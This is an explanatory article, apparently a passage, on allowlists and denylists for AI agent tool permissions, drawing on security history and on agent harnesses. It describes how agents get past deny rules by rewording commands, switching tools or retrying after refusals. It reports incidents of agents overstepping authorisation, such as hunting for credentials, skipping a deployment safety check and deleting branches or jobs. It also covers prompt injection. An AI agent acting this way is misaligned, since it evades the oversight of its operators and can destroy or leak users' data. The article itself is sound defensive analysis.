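# Allowlists and Denylists for AI Agent Tool Permissions

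## How an agent's permission rules work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It can read files, run programs, send messages or fetch web pages, and it picks these actions as it goes, so nobody can review them all in advance. Whoever deploys an agent therefore gives it a permission policy, a set of rules that a program applies to every action before it runs. Most of these rules are written as allowlists, which list permitted actions, or denylists, which list forbidden ones.

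No list covers everything an agent might try, so a policy also needs a default for actions that no rule matches. A default-deny policy refuses these actions, and a default-permit policy allows them. Security engineers came to prefer default-deny well before language models existed, but it blocks useful actions that nobody thought to list, which account for much of an agent's value.

### The loop and the tool call

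A program called the harness sends the model a user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a message. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

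A tool call is one such request, consisting of a tool name and a set of named arguments. In one of Bolin's samples, the name is `shell`, and the arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the directory in which to run it. The model only writes the request, and other software has to carry it out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The permission check happens between these two steps, so a rule differs from an instruction. According to Anthropic's reference page on permission rules for Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

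Tools differ widely in the range of actions they allow. A customer-service agent might have a tool called `issue_refund` with two arguments, an order number and an amount. The tool can be misused, but a programmer can define the acceptable calls in a line or two: the order must exist, the refund must not exceed the price, and anything above 50 dollars goes to a manager. A shell tool passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter. That line can start any program on the machine with any options, or chain several programs together. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a dedicated tool gives the harness typed arguments it can inspect and gate, whereas a shell tool gives it only a command string, "the same shape for every action".

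Shell commands are also open-ended because one command can create a new program and the next can run it. Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool* shows an agent installing a library, writing a short Python script and running the script in three calls. The script did not exist when the user typed the request, so nobody could have assessed it while writing a permission list. Developers accept this because the shell works so well. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid describes removing all of an agent's tools except a shell and a media viewer, after which it completed about as many tasks as before. This was one developer's informal trial, but he also observes that coding agents have begun to use the shell to read, edit and search even when they have dedicated tools for those tasks.

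### What the list names, and what happens to the rest

People often say "allowlist" when they mean default-deny, and "denylist" when they mean default-permit. NIST, the US standards institute, encourages this usage by equating blacklisting with a "deny-by-exception" policy and whitelisting with "deny-all, permit-by-exception", so each term specifies both the list and the default.

Agent products have separate settings for whether a list names permitted or forbidden actions and for what happens to a call that the list does not match. The three common defaults for unmatched calls are to ask a person, refuse the call or run it. A Claude Code user can write one set of allow and deny rules and then change the default by switching mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, unlisted calls of any consequence prompt for approval in Manual mode, are refused in `dontAsk` mode and run immediately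 in `bypassPermissions` mode, with a few hard-coded exceptions. In auto mode, a second model decides. Deny rules hold in every mode, but allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` because unlisted calls run anyway. Docker offers the same three defaults for its own agent under the names `balanced`, `restricted` and `autonomous`.

A reader can learn little from a settings file full of deny rules without knowing the default, and the rules can even be misleading. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* course slides reproduce the instructor's own configuration, which has an allowlist, a denylist of about twenty notoriously destructive actions, and a mode that otherwise requires approval for most commands. One allowlist entry is just `Bash`, which approves every shell command and, in that mode, makes the shell policy default-permit. The instructor acknowledges this and relies on having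 saved all important work elsewhere. Auto mode is an exception because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code drops blanket shell entries when a session enters that mode and restores them when it leaves.

An agent can ask for permission only when somebody is there to answer. According to UT Austin's slides on unattended systems, programmers should never treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. In an unattended run that starts in Manual mode, Claude Code accordingly refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for approval, unless the developer has provided another way to approve it.

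### Two kinds of error

Let *U* be the set of all possible calls, *A* the allowlist and *D* the denylist. A default-deny policy permits only the calls in *A*, while a default-permit policy permits *U* − *D*, every call not on the denylist. If the two lists do not overlap, both policies permit every call in *A*, and they differ only on *U* − (*A* ∪ *D*), the calls on neither list.

Let *H* be the set of harmful calls in *U*. A policy can fail by allowing a harmful call (a missed harm) or by blocking a legitimate one (a false refusal).

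| Policy | Missed harms | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny | *A* ∩ *H* (harmful calls on the allowlist) | *U* − (*A* ∪ *H*) (legitimate calls left off it) |
| Default-permit | *H* − *D* (harmful calls left off the denylist) | *D* − *H* (legitimate calls on the denylist) |

If the lists are incomplete but otherwise correct, the allowlist contains only legitimate calls (*A* ∩ *H* is empty) and the denylist contains only harmful ones (*D* − *H* is empty). Every legitimate call missing from the allowlist is then a false refusal, and every harmful call missing from the denylist is a missed harm. People tend to notice a false refusal at once because the agent stalls, and someone adds a rule, but a missed harm may go unnoticed for weeks.

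Default-deny protects a system only if every allowlist entry is safe, which is hard to ensure. Anthropic's guide to the shell tool includes a sample checker that accepts a command if its first word is one of nine harmless-looking programs, among them `ls`, `cat` and `find`. But `find` has an option that deletes whatever it finds, so the checker would accept `find . -delete`, which empties the current folder. Anthropic calls the checker a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolation as the real control.

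To compare policies numerically, researchers need a sample of real agent calls, because proportions of an unbounded set of possible calls are meaningless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, defines two rates over such samples. The false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions that get through, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of benign actions that are blocked. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, since an empty allowlist under default-deny blocks every action and an empty denylist under default-permit allows every action.

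### Rules match text, and harm lies in effects

A list entry is a pattern that the harness compares with the name and arguments of a call, but whether the call does harm depends on what happens when it runs. Anthropic notes that a rule against commands beginning `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. An agent can also change what a command does without changing its text. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file names as its test script, so editing that file can change what the command does. File paths have a similar weakness. In an example from UT Austin, the path `exports/latest` is inside the folder the agent may read, but it is a symbolic link, or pointer, to a payroll directory outside that folder.

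Harnesses can match commands to rules more accurately by analysing the commands first. Claude Code splits a chain such as `npm test && git push` into its parts and requires permission for each. It also strips harmless wrappers such as `timeout`, which only limits how long a program runs. But a command's text doesn't always show what it will affect. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes whichever folder the variable `DIR` names when the command runs. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier blocks such a deletion by default if nothing in the conversation given to the classifier assigns the variable. The agent can clear the block by writing out the literal path.

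Strictly, *H* is a set of calls made in particular circumstances, while *A* and *D* match only the text of a call. If the same text is harmful on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, a fixed list of any length will be wrong on one of those days.

### Six calls under three policies

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing invoice test in a JavaScript project. The agent reads a source file, runs the tests, installs a package that the project already declares, deletes the build folder, pushes its change to the shared `main` branch, and uploads a debug log to a public paste site for a colleague to read. The push is harmful because it bypasses the team's review, which all changes must go through before they reach `main`. The upload is harmful because the log contains a customer's access token. The other calls are legitimate, including the deletion, since the build folder holds only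 files that the next build will recreate.

The allowlist contains file reads inside the project and `npm test`. The denylist contains commands that begin with `rm -rf` or with `git push --force`, which overwrites other people's history. Under the third policy, the agent uses both lists and asks about any action that neither one matches.

| Call | Legitimate? | Allowlist, refuse the rest | Denylist, run the rest | Both lists, ask about the rest |
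|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/invoice.js` | Yes | Run | Run | Run |
| `npm test` | Yes | Run | Run | Run |
| `npm install` (declared package) | Yes | Refuse: false refusal | Run | Ask |
| `rm -rf build` | Yes | Refuse: false refusal | Refuse: false refusal | Refuse: false refusal |
| `git push origin main` | No | Refuse | Run: missed harm | Ask |
| `curl -T debug.log` to a paste site | No | Refuse | Run: missed harm | Ask |

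Default-deny blocks every harmful action in this example, but it also blocks two actions the developer wanted. If the tests cannot run without the missing package, the job stops there. Default-permit gets further but allows two harmful actions, because the denylist's author thought of forced pushes but not of ordinary pushes or uploads. It also blocks a harmless deletion, because `rm -rf build` starts with the same characters as `rm -rf /`. Most short denylists have entries like this one, which block more than the harm they were meant to prevent.

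The policy that asks produces three prompts for one small repair, and its errors depend on the developer's answers. A developer who accepts every prompt gets the outcomes in the default-permit column, and one who rejects every prompt gets those in the default-deny column. This holds beyond these six calls because, with both lists in force, accepting every prompt permits *U* − *D* and rejecting every prompt permits *A*. Asking improves on both defaults only to the extent that the developer tells good calls from bad ones.

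The results depend heavily on the "Legitimate?" column, which reasonable people fill in differently. In March 2026 Anthropic listed pushing directly to `main` among the actions that auto mode blocked by default. According to its current documentation, Anthropic allows a push to any branch of the repository in use, including the default branch, subject to checks on the content and on branches whose names suggest a deployment. For the many developers who work alone and routinely push to `main`, the default-deny policy above makes three false refusals, while the denylist misses only one harmful action. Deleting a build folder left over from yesterday is also ambiguous, because Anthropic's defaults allow file operations in the working directory but block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

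### Where harmful calls come from

Anthropic lists four ways an agent can come to make a harmful call. It describes overeager initiative as the most common, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The company's incident log includes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another that retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check. Another way is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a disposable test one. The two can be hard to tell apart, as when an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job on the cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

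In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and so turns the agent to the outsider's purpose. Lastly, a model might have aims of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it. Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, uses only two categories, accidents and prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection.

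The cause of an unwanted call affects how well a permission list works against it. A careless or overeager agent writes its commands in the usual form, so a deny rule for that form will often catch them. Someone who plants instructions can choose a different form, and so could a model with aims of its own. UT Austin's slides therefore treat deny patterns on command strings as guardrails against accidents. The log upload in the example could come from an agent trying to help, an agent that mistakes a paste site for an internal one, a hidden line in a README, or a model pursuing its own aim of leaking the data. The allowlist refuses the upload in all four cases because it has no entry for uploads. A new deny rule for `curl -T` would probably catch the first two, but an attacker or a model with its own aims could avoid the rule by using a different program.

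## The security argument against listing what is forbidden

Attackers were bypassing deny rules long before language models had shell access. The classic argument for default-deny comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting information stored in shared computers. One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

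Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons to deny access by default, neither of which depends on how many harmful things exist. First, the designers of a large system will give some parts of it too little thought, and denying access by default protects those parts. Second, a mistaken refusal is soon noticed, whereas normal use may never reveal a mistaken permission.

Thirty years later, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the early firewall designer Marcus Ranum (2005) ranked default permit as the worst idea in the field. His second was "enumerating badness", which means defending a system by listing what is harmful. He considers it a special case of default permit, common enough to deserve its own entry, and tells readers to suspect it wherever software needs regular updates to a list of threats.

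Taken together, the two texts give an argument with four premises:

1. Harmful things are many, their number grows, and nobody knows all of them.
2. The things a user needs are few, and the user knows what they are.
3. A gap in an allowlist shows itself as a refusal, and somebody fixes it. A gap in a denylist stays silent until it does damage.
4. A rule reliably identifies the thing it names.

Ranum argues for premises 1 and 2, and Saltzer and Schroeder for premise 3. They leave premise 4 largely undefended, although both arguments depend on it. Saltzer and Schroeder come closest when they require a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, but identifying the requester doesn't establish what a file will do once it runs. The consequences also differ depending on which premise is false. If users need many things, default-deny remains safe but produces too many false refusals to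 be practical. If rules misidentify things, neither kind of list does what its author intended.

### 75,000 viruses against 30 programs

Ranum's best-known example compares the viruses an antivirus package recognizes with the programs on his own computer. A conventional antivirus scanner uses a denylist of signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files. In 2005 a typical package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. The denylist was therefore about 2,500 times as long as the allowlist that could replace it, and he cites industry analysts' estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month. A computer that ran only those 30 programs would block all 75,000 viruses, and any new ones, without anyone having to identify them.

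The comparison is lopsided, though, because the 75,000 viruses were spread over the whole world and the 30 programs were on one machine. Bontchev (2007), in *The dark side of whitelisting*, compared both worldwide and got the opposite result. Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, had heard a talk from Bit9, a company trying to build a global allowlist. Bit9 had listed 2.7 billion files and was aiming for 10 billion. Microsoft, IBM, SourceForge and Mozilla alone produced about 1.35 million new executable files a day, while antivirus companies faced roughly 5,000 new malicious programs a month. On those figures, new legitimate files outnumbered new malicious programs by about 8,000 to one.

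Some of that gap comes from the units being counted, since one application can contain hundreds of files and malware comes in many copies. Bontchev describes the Storm trojans (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones), whose server generated a new variant for every download and released about 54,000 in a week. Even with each variant counted separately, the four producers are still ahead by more than 150 to one. Ranum's remark that dozens or hundreds of malicious items exist for every legitimate application looks wrong on this evidence, at least as a claim about the world.

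His argument does not depend on the remark, because it requires only that the list for a particular machine be short. Bontchev grants that the software on one computer stays more or less constant, but doubts that the owner can tell which of it is good. The owner has to start from a clean machine, and most people can check that only by running a scanner, which is itself a denylist. The owner then has to judge every new program before adding it, and people who could do that reliably would rarely get infected in the first place.

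Buying an allowlist from a vendor passes this problem to the vendor but does not solve it. In Dark Reading's *The Real Dirt on Whitelisting*, the Gartner analyst John Pescatore explains that vendors ran candidate programs through about 20 antivirus products before approving them. A trojan that none of the 20 recognised could still end up on the allowlist.

### How long a gap stays open

The early firewalls that Ranum describes blocked incoming telnet, rlogin and FTP, which let people log in to a machine or transfer files remotely, and allowed everything else through. When somebody found a flaw in an unblocked service, the administrator had to learn of it and close the gap before an attacker exploited it. That was manageable while people knew of only about 15 ways into a network. Ranum thinks the worms of the 1990s, programs that spread between machines by themselves, should have ended the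 practice, but traffic inside most networks could still go anywhere in 2005.

Antivirus signatures usually can't block a malicious program until it has harmed someone, because the company needs a sample to write the signature, and samples come from victims. Bontchev observes that this works tolerably for viruses, which copy themselves, so a signature taken from an early victim protects the later ones. Trojans, however, are often made for a single attack, and by the time the company has a sample, the attacker may never use that file again.

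Phishing provides the best measurements of how long new threats stay off a denylist. A phishing site imitates a bank or other trusted service to collect passwords, and browsers block known phishing addresses while opening all others. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009) reports two tests of eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old. Most of the toolbars' lists caught less than 20% of the sites at the start. Twelve hours later each list contained between 47% and 83% of them, but 63% of the campaigns had lasted less than two hours, so most had ended before the lists caught up. Two tools that supplemented their lists with heuristics, general rules for recognising a suspicious page, caught significantly more at the start.

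Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, compared the detection delay with the times at which victims arrived. The average attack ran for 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and detection came nine hours after the first visit. A denylist with that delay protects only people who would have visited in the last twelve hours. Their data covered only attacks connected with PayPal, a limit that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove in *7 Days Later*.

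Lee and colleagues collected 286,237 phishing addresses over five months from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Their crawler visited each site every 30 minutes until the site failed to respond three times in a row. They then looked for the addresses in Google Safe Browsing, the denylist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use.

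| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Life of a site after the feed reported it | Median 5.46 hours, mean 54 hours |
| Share of sites that Google listed | 18.4% |
| Time until Google listed a site | Median 5.8 hours, mean 4.5 days |
| Median life of sites that Google listed | 7.86 hours |
| Median life of sites that Google never listed | 2.67 hours |

The low share isn't entirely the list's fault, since many of the unlisted sites disappeared within a few hours, perhaps before Google had a chance to find them. But Lee and colleagues measured time from when the feed reported a site, so they left out any harm it had done before then. The proportion of listings that came too late is less certain, because the paper describes its 83.93% figure in two ways: as the share of phishing sites that were down before Google detected them, and as the share of Google's detections that came after the site was down.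 Only the second description is consistent with Google never detecting four-fifths of the sites.

The delay looks much longer when measured from the day a domain was registered. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median of 16.3 days between registration and listing for domains that phishers registered themselves, and 86 days for legitimate domains that they had taken over. These figures are a poor measure of how long victims were exposed, because a phisher can leave a domain idle for weeks before using it, and a legitimate domain may be years old when somebody breaks in. The toolbar tests and Google's results also don't show whether denylists improved between 2009 and 2025, since the samples and the lists differ. In both, however, the lists took hours to catch sites that lasted only hours, which strongly supports the claim that a denylist's gaps go unnoticed until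 they do damage.

The other half of premise 3, that an allowlist's gaps get noticed and fixed, is true of missing entries but does not cover wrong ones. Bontchev doubts that a company examining a couple of million new files a day could avoid approving some malicious ones, and he asks what would stop a large firm from paying to have its own intrusive software approved. Users can also add wrong entries when an allowlist program blocks an unfamiliar file and asks them whether it is legitimate, because most of them cannot tell.

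### What a rule fails to name

Ranum's 30 programs make a short list only if each entry stands for a known set of behaviours. Bontchev challenges this assumption by asking what counts as a program. Ordinary computers store code and data in the same way, so JavaScript is data to a text editor but a program to the browser that runs it. An allowlist of executable files that includes Microsoft Word also allows the macros inside Word documents, which are small programs. A careful vendor could check macros too, but people had also written viruses in the scripting languages of chat programs and of WinHex, an editor for raw file contents, and few vendors would have thought to check those.

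An attacker can also run code without a macro, by corrupting a field in a document so that Word mishandles it and runs code hidden elsewhere in the file. The allowlist will block a second program if this code saves one to disk and tries to start it. But the hidden code runs inside Word, an approved program, and can do anything the user can do. To stop it, the allowlist would have to block Word or every document from outside, and either would make the machine nearly useless.

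Firewall rules have the same weakness. The CodeRed worm arrived as a web request on port 80, the standard port for web traffic, and exploited a flaw in a system library. It spread from memory to memory without ever existing as a file. A default-deny firewall in front of a web server has to allow port 80, so it would have let the worm in. Bontchev thought a denylist did better here because a filter could recognise and drop the worm's request, whereas he considered an allowlist of network packets hopeless.

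Denylists misidentify things at least as often. The Storm server evaded exact signatures by changing the file at every download. Lee and colleagues found an Instagram phishing campaign that changed its redirect destination nine times in 24 hours. They calculate that Google was 8.24 times less likely to list web addresses that redirect visitors. Blocking the underlying network addresses would not help much, because 99.8% of those in their data belonged to delivery services that legitimate websites also use.

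Premise 4 is therefore false as a general statement, but denylists and allowlists still take different amounts of work to get past. Storm's operators could use automation to evade a list of forbidden files. To get past an allowlist, they would have needed an approved program with a suitable flaw or scripting language, and Bontchev's long catalogue of such programs suggests that many machines had one.

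### The charge of idealism

Miessler answered the essay soon after it appeared, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*. He calls listing the good things a great idea, and adds that it would also be great if all programmers were security experts. He argues that administrators mostly maintain systems that others wrote, and can barely get patches installed, let alone change the basis on which programs run. He thinks Ranum's ideas belong in the design of future products. He compares holding them against today's administrators to criticising the local police because nobody would need them if everyone were nice.

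Executives had already raised a version of this objection with Ranum, telling him that no one could know every application on a complicated company network. He replied by asking how a chief technology officer could have no idea what the company's technology was doing, and argued that planning for capacity or disasters requires at least a vague idea. A vague idea is enough for a capacity plan but not for an allowlist, because omitting even one program that someone needs stops their work. Ranum made a stronger reply in a 2011 debate with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. As Tubin (2013) summarises it on a security vendor's blog, Ranum held that denylists had failed to keep up with malware and that companies should accept the burden of managing an allowlist. He thereby conceded that the burden is real, which left the two sides arguing about whether it was justified.

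Home users had mostly rejected products that allowed only known, unaltered software. Bontchev lists several that were very good at stopping viruses, but all of them had vanished from the market by 2007. He calls scanners the weakest form of protection, but people bought them because they give clear results, such as the name of a virus and an offer to remove it.

Schneier, in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, raises a more basic objection than the administrator's lack of time. He argues that computers are so complicated and their applications so varied that it makes no sense to limit users to a specific set of applications. Pescatore likewise thought most companies had to let their staff install other software. People buy general-purpose computers partly to run software they haven't heard of yet, so even an owner who knows every program on the machine today cannot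 list the programs they will want next year.

Schneier himself gives the best reply to this objection, which is the iPhone. Apple approves every program before it can run on the phone, and he noted that this had not hurt sales. Bontchev had predicted in 2007 that any company whose product relied exclusively on allowlisting would fail. The iPhone's success suggests that a computer with many uses can work under default-deny if someone other than the user maintains the list and keeps adding to it. Schneier thought manufacturers did this mainly for economic control, and he worried about the loss of liberty. He expected allowlists to spread anyway, and he thought users who wanted control of their own machines would resist, more likely by using a denylist than by keeping their own allowlist.

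In *Hacking*, a message to a security mailing list eleven days after Ranum's essay, Cruz (2005) agreed entirely with Ranum about default permit but thought the yes-or-no form of most security decisions was a bigger problem. A program either ran with full privileges or did not run at all. Under such a system, one mistaken entry on an allowlist can expose the entire machine, so the owner has to be strict about what goes on it.

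### Machines with one job

Ranum's most convincing example is a bank's website. The bank wanted to use its load balancer, a device that distributes incoming requests among servers, to divert known attacks to a dead address. Ranum persuaded the bank to have the load balancer instead compare each request with a complete list of correctly formed addresses on the site and send everything else to a separate, locked-down server that held only images and error pages. He reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well", but this is his own judgement and he gives no figures.

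The bank could write this list because it had built the site. Every legitimate request was for a page its own programmers had made, so there were few pages to list and the bank knew them all. A page missing from the list would fail the first time a tester or customer clicked on it, and the fix was obvious. The rules were also more detailed than a port rule, which admits anything addressed to a web server. A worm's malformed request was unlikely to look like a request for one of the bank's pages. This was close to the allowlist for network traffic that Bontchev considered hopeless, but it was feasible because it covered one site instead of the whole internet.

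Most importantly, nobody had a legitimate reason to ask the site for something new. Customers might want a feature the bank did not offer, but they could not get it by typing an unlisted address, so blocking those addresses did them no harm. Schneier's examples are computers in hotel lobbies and airline lounges, where guests get a browser and a few business programs. Bontchev would add tightly controlled offices, where a competent administrator chooses a few programs and nobody may install others.

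Allowlists also suit a machine with many uses if unlisted items trigger something milder than refusal. In 1994 Ranum wrote a program for a firewall product to alert administrators to unusual log entries. His first version searched for entries known to be bad. His second version discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, a method he called "artificial ignorance". It turned up faults he would never have thought to look for. An incomplete list gave the administrator a few more lines to read but did not stop any work.

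Schneier describes passport control in similar terms. Officers let some people through, arrest others on sight, and question the rest. Pescatore expected software to need the same middle category, a "greylist" for programs on neither list.

### What a denylist was still good for

Even people who accepted Ranum's argument saw some use for denylists. The programmer Jeff Atwood, in a blog post also titled *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, calls them fatally flawed as a primary defence but acceptable "in helper roles for spot fixes".

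Kurt Wismer (2008), in *the blacklist value proposition*, explains why such fixes keep being necessary. An allowlist product might control ordinary programs but not scripts in some obscure language. If somebody writes a malicious script in that language, the vendor can release a rule against it at once, while extending the product to cover the language would take more time and money than a single script justifies. The vendor can extend the product later if the language becomes popular with attackers. Wismer expects this to recur with any preventive measure, because each has exceptions that its designers did not foresee. He also points out that threats do not stay new, so a denylist that misses one at first can still stop it later.

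A denylist works only if the threat comes back in a recognisable form. Viruses do, because they copy themselves. Schneier's example of a denylist that works is a casino's, which lets nearly everyone in while staff look out for a small number of known individuals. It works because the casino has the staff to watch the floor, and because barred gamblers can't change their appearance at every visit the way Storm changed its form at every download.

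## What denylists miss when an agent does the acting

An agent trying to delete a file can easily use a different program on each attempt, and all of those programs may already be on the machine.

Ranum argued that nobody can list everything harmful. That is true of the commands an agent might run, but less obviously true of the harms themselves. Most developers could quickly name the harms they fear from a coding agent, such as lost files, leaked passwords or a broken production system. But a denylist has to list commands, tool names or addresses, which correspond only loosely to harms. Many programs can cause the same harm, and some of them also do essential work. The same command can be harmless or ruinous depending on what it acts on and whether anyone authorised it.

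### Many programs, one effect

Suppose a computer has 60 programs that can delete a file, and a developer tries to prevent deletions by putting 8 of them on a denylist. The other 52 still work, and an agent that tries another route after a refusal needs only one of them. If the agent picked programs at random and never repeated one, it would succeed after 1.15 attempts on average. Blocking 50 of the 60 would raise the average to about 5.5, which is still very few for an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

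Real agents do not pick at random. They have habits, and a sensible developer lists the programs they habitually use. Let *p* be the share of unwanted deletions that the agent first attempts with a listed program, and let *r* be the share of refusals after which it deletes the file with an unlisted program instead. The share of unwanted deletions that go through is then

(1 − *p*) + *pr*.

In an invented example, the 8 programs on a denylist account for 95% of an agent's first attempts at unwanted deletions. If the agent always gives up when refused, 5% of the deletions succeed. If it finds another way to delete the files half the time, 52.5% succeed. The value of a short denylist therefore depends mostly on how the agent reacts to a refusal, which the list's author does not control.

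There is good reason to expect *r* to be well above zero. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI optimises its coding agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle. In the system they describe, a second model reviews the agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. After a denial, the agent finds an acceptable solution more than half the time.

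That persistence is welcome when the new route is safer, such as moving a file to a backup folder instead of deleting it. But a denylist can't favour the safer route. If the agent's next command matches no rule, a default-permit policy allows it, even if it deletes the same file another way.

Vendors try to reduce *r* with instructions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an agent whose action is denied is told not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or else ask the user. Anthropic sends a similar instruction when the model that reviews actions in auto mode blocks one, and it stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. These instructions help with a well-meaning agent but do little once a prompt injection has redirected it. A limit on denials works only if most of the available routes are blocked. With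 8 of 60 programs on the denylist, an agent choosing at random would be refused three times in a row about once in 600 runs.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 public denylists and found that, depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the denylists meant to block it still left some way to do it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, removed its denylist for automatically run commands in 2025. Its *Changelog* presents dropping the denylist in favour of allowlists as a security improvement.

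An agent can also switch tools. Claude Code has built-in tools for reading and editing files, and a shell that can start other programs to read and edit the same files. The University of Vermont warns staff and students that a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other. If a developer blocks the file tools from opening a folder of payroll records, the agent may still be able to read them through the shell, depending on which programs the shell can start and whether anything else restricts those programs.

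This again concerns premise 4, the assumption that a rule reliably identifies the thing it names. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule on a shell command covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes, and users should not treat the rule as a security boundary around the program. Bontchev made much the same complaint about antivirus signatures, but evading a signature required someone to produce a new file, whereas the operating system already includes alternatives to a denied command.

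### Programs too useful to forbid

A developer who knew all 60 programs would still leave some of them off the denylist because the agent needs them for ordinary work. A language interpreter can delete files, but the agent also uses it to run tests. The version-control program that saves the agent's work can also discard a week's worth of it. Package managers fetch the libraries a project needs and can run code that strangers wrote. Forbidding any of these programs would prevent a few harmful calls but would also block a great many legitimate ones, so the developer accepts the missed harms. Researching obscure programs won't close this gap, because the developer left it deliberately.

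To forbid the dangerous uses of a program in Claude Code and leave the rest alone, a developer must list every dangerous use and write a separate deny rule for each, and each rule still matches only certain wordings. Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. If a developer forbids everything that a cloud provider's command-line program can do, the agent cannot use it even to list files, even if the developer adds that harmless command to the allowlist.

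Narrow rules do not work at all for interpreters. The command that runs a script contains the script's name, but any harm is in the script itself. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give this as the reason Cursor lets the model that reviews its agent's actions open files before deciding. An interpreter is designed to run whatever instructions it receives, whereas Microsoft Word needed a macro or a flaw before it would run hostile ones.

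Anthropic itself has had to write what is in effect a denylist of allow rules, which Claude Code drops in auto mode. The list covers rules that allow all shell commands, anything run by a common interpreter, or the commands package managers use to run scripts. Anthropic based it on the rules it has found people using, and concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". If the list misses a rule, that rule stays in force and the commands matching it run without review.

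### The same call, harmless or ruinous

Even a denylist that included every dangerous program and option would not be enough because, as Gomes and McPeak put it, a command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. Anthropic's incident log includes attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database. A developer may run the same migration repeatedly on a test copy, and the command can be identical each time because many projects keep the database's address in a separate setting.

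Anthropic adapted four other incidents from that log for its March 2026 account of auto mode. They allow a rough test of whether a rule written beforehand could have caught them.

The easiest case is the deployment that the agent retried with the safety check turned off. A rule against the option it used would have stopped the second attempt. The team presumably knows its own deployment program, the option has a documented name, and people rarely need it in ordinary work. The team would have to think of the rule in advance and lift it if the check itself broke, but that is a small burden.

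A rule could also have caught the deletion of remote branches, but it would have blocked more legitimate work. Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, kept locally on a developer's machine or remotely on a shared server. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. A rule against deleting remote branches would have blocked the command if the rule matched its wording. But teams routinely delete finished branches from their servers, and another user who typed the same request might have wanted exactly that. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, that the deletion was irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the local branches, none of which appears in the text of the command.

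In the third incident, an agent trying to share a script for debugging composed a command to post it on GitHub's Gist, a service for publishing code snippets. A rule naming Gist would have blocked that command, but it would also have blocked the harmless sharing of code that is already public, and it would not have blocked posts to the many other sites that accept pasted text. The call was dangerous because the user might consider this particular script confidential.

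No list of commands could have stopped the agent that guessed which job on the cluster its user wanted to cancel, because the right command and the wrong one differ only in the job's identifier. The developer cannot list the identifiers of other people's jobs in advance, since most of those jobs do not exist yet, and a rule against cancelling any job would block the user's request. Permissions that let people cancel only their own jobs would have protected a colleague's job, but those are set on the account and apply to every program that uses it. They would not have helped if the user had two jobs with similar names and the agent picked the wrong one.

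Anthropic chose these examples to show what its reviewing model is for, so they probably favour cases that a fixed list handles badly. An unselected sample might contain more skipped checks and fewer guessed jobs. Still, judging these incidents requires information that a pattern written in advance doesn't contain. Judging the branch deletion requires knowing what the user asked for, judging the script requires some idea of what is confidential, and judging the job requires knowing who owns it.

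A rule can instead describe the harm in plain English. Anthropic's default policy for auto mode has more than twenty such rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted material, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. One forbids modifying jobs that the agent did not create, which describes the guessed cancellation well enough even though nobody knew the job's name beforehand. So harms can be listed, more or less, if the entries describe effects. But a program that compares text cannot apply such a rule, because applying it takes judgement, which will sometimes be wrong.

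### Lists of forbidden sites

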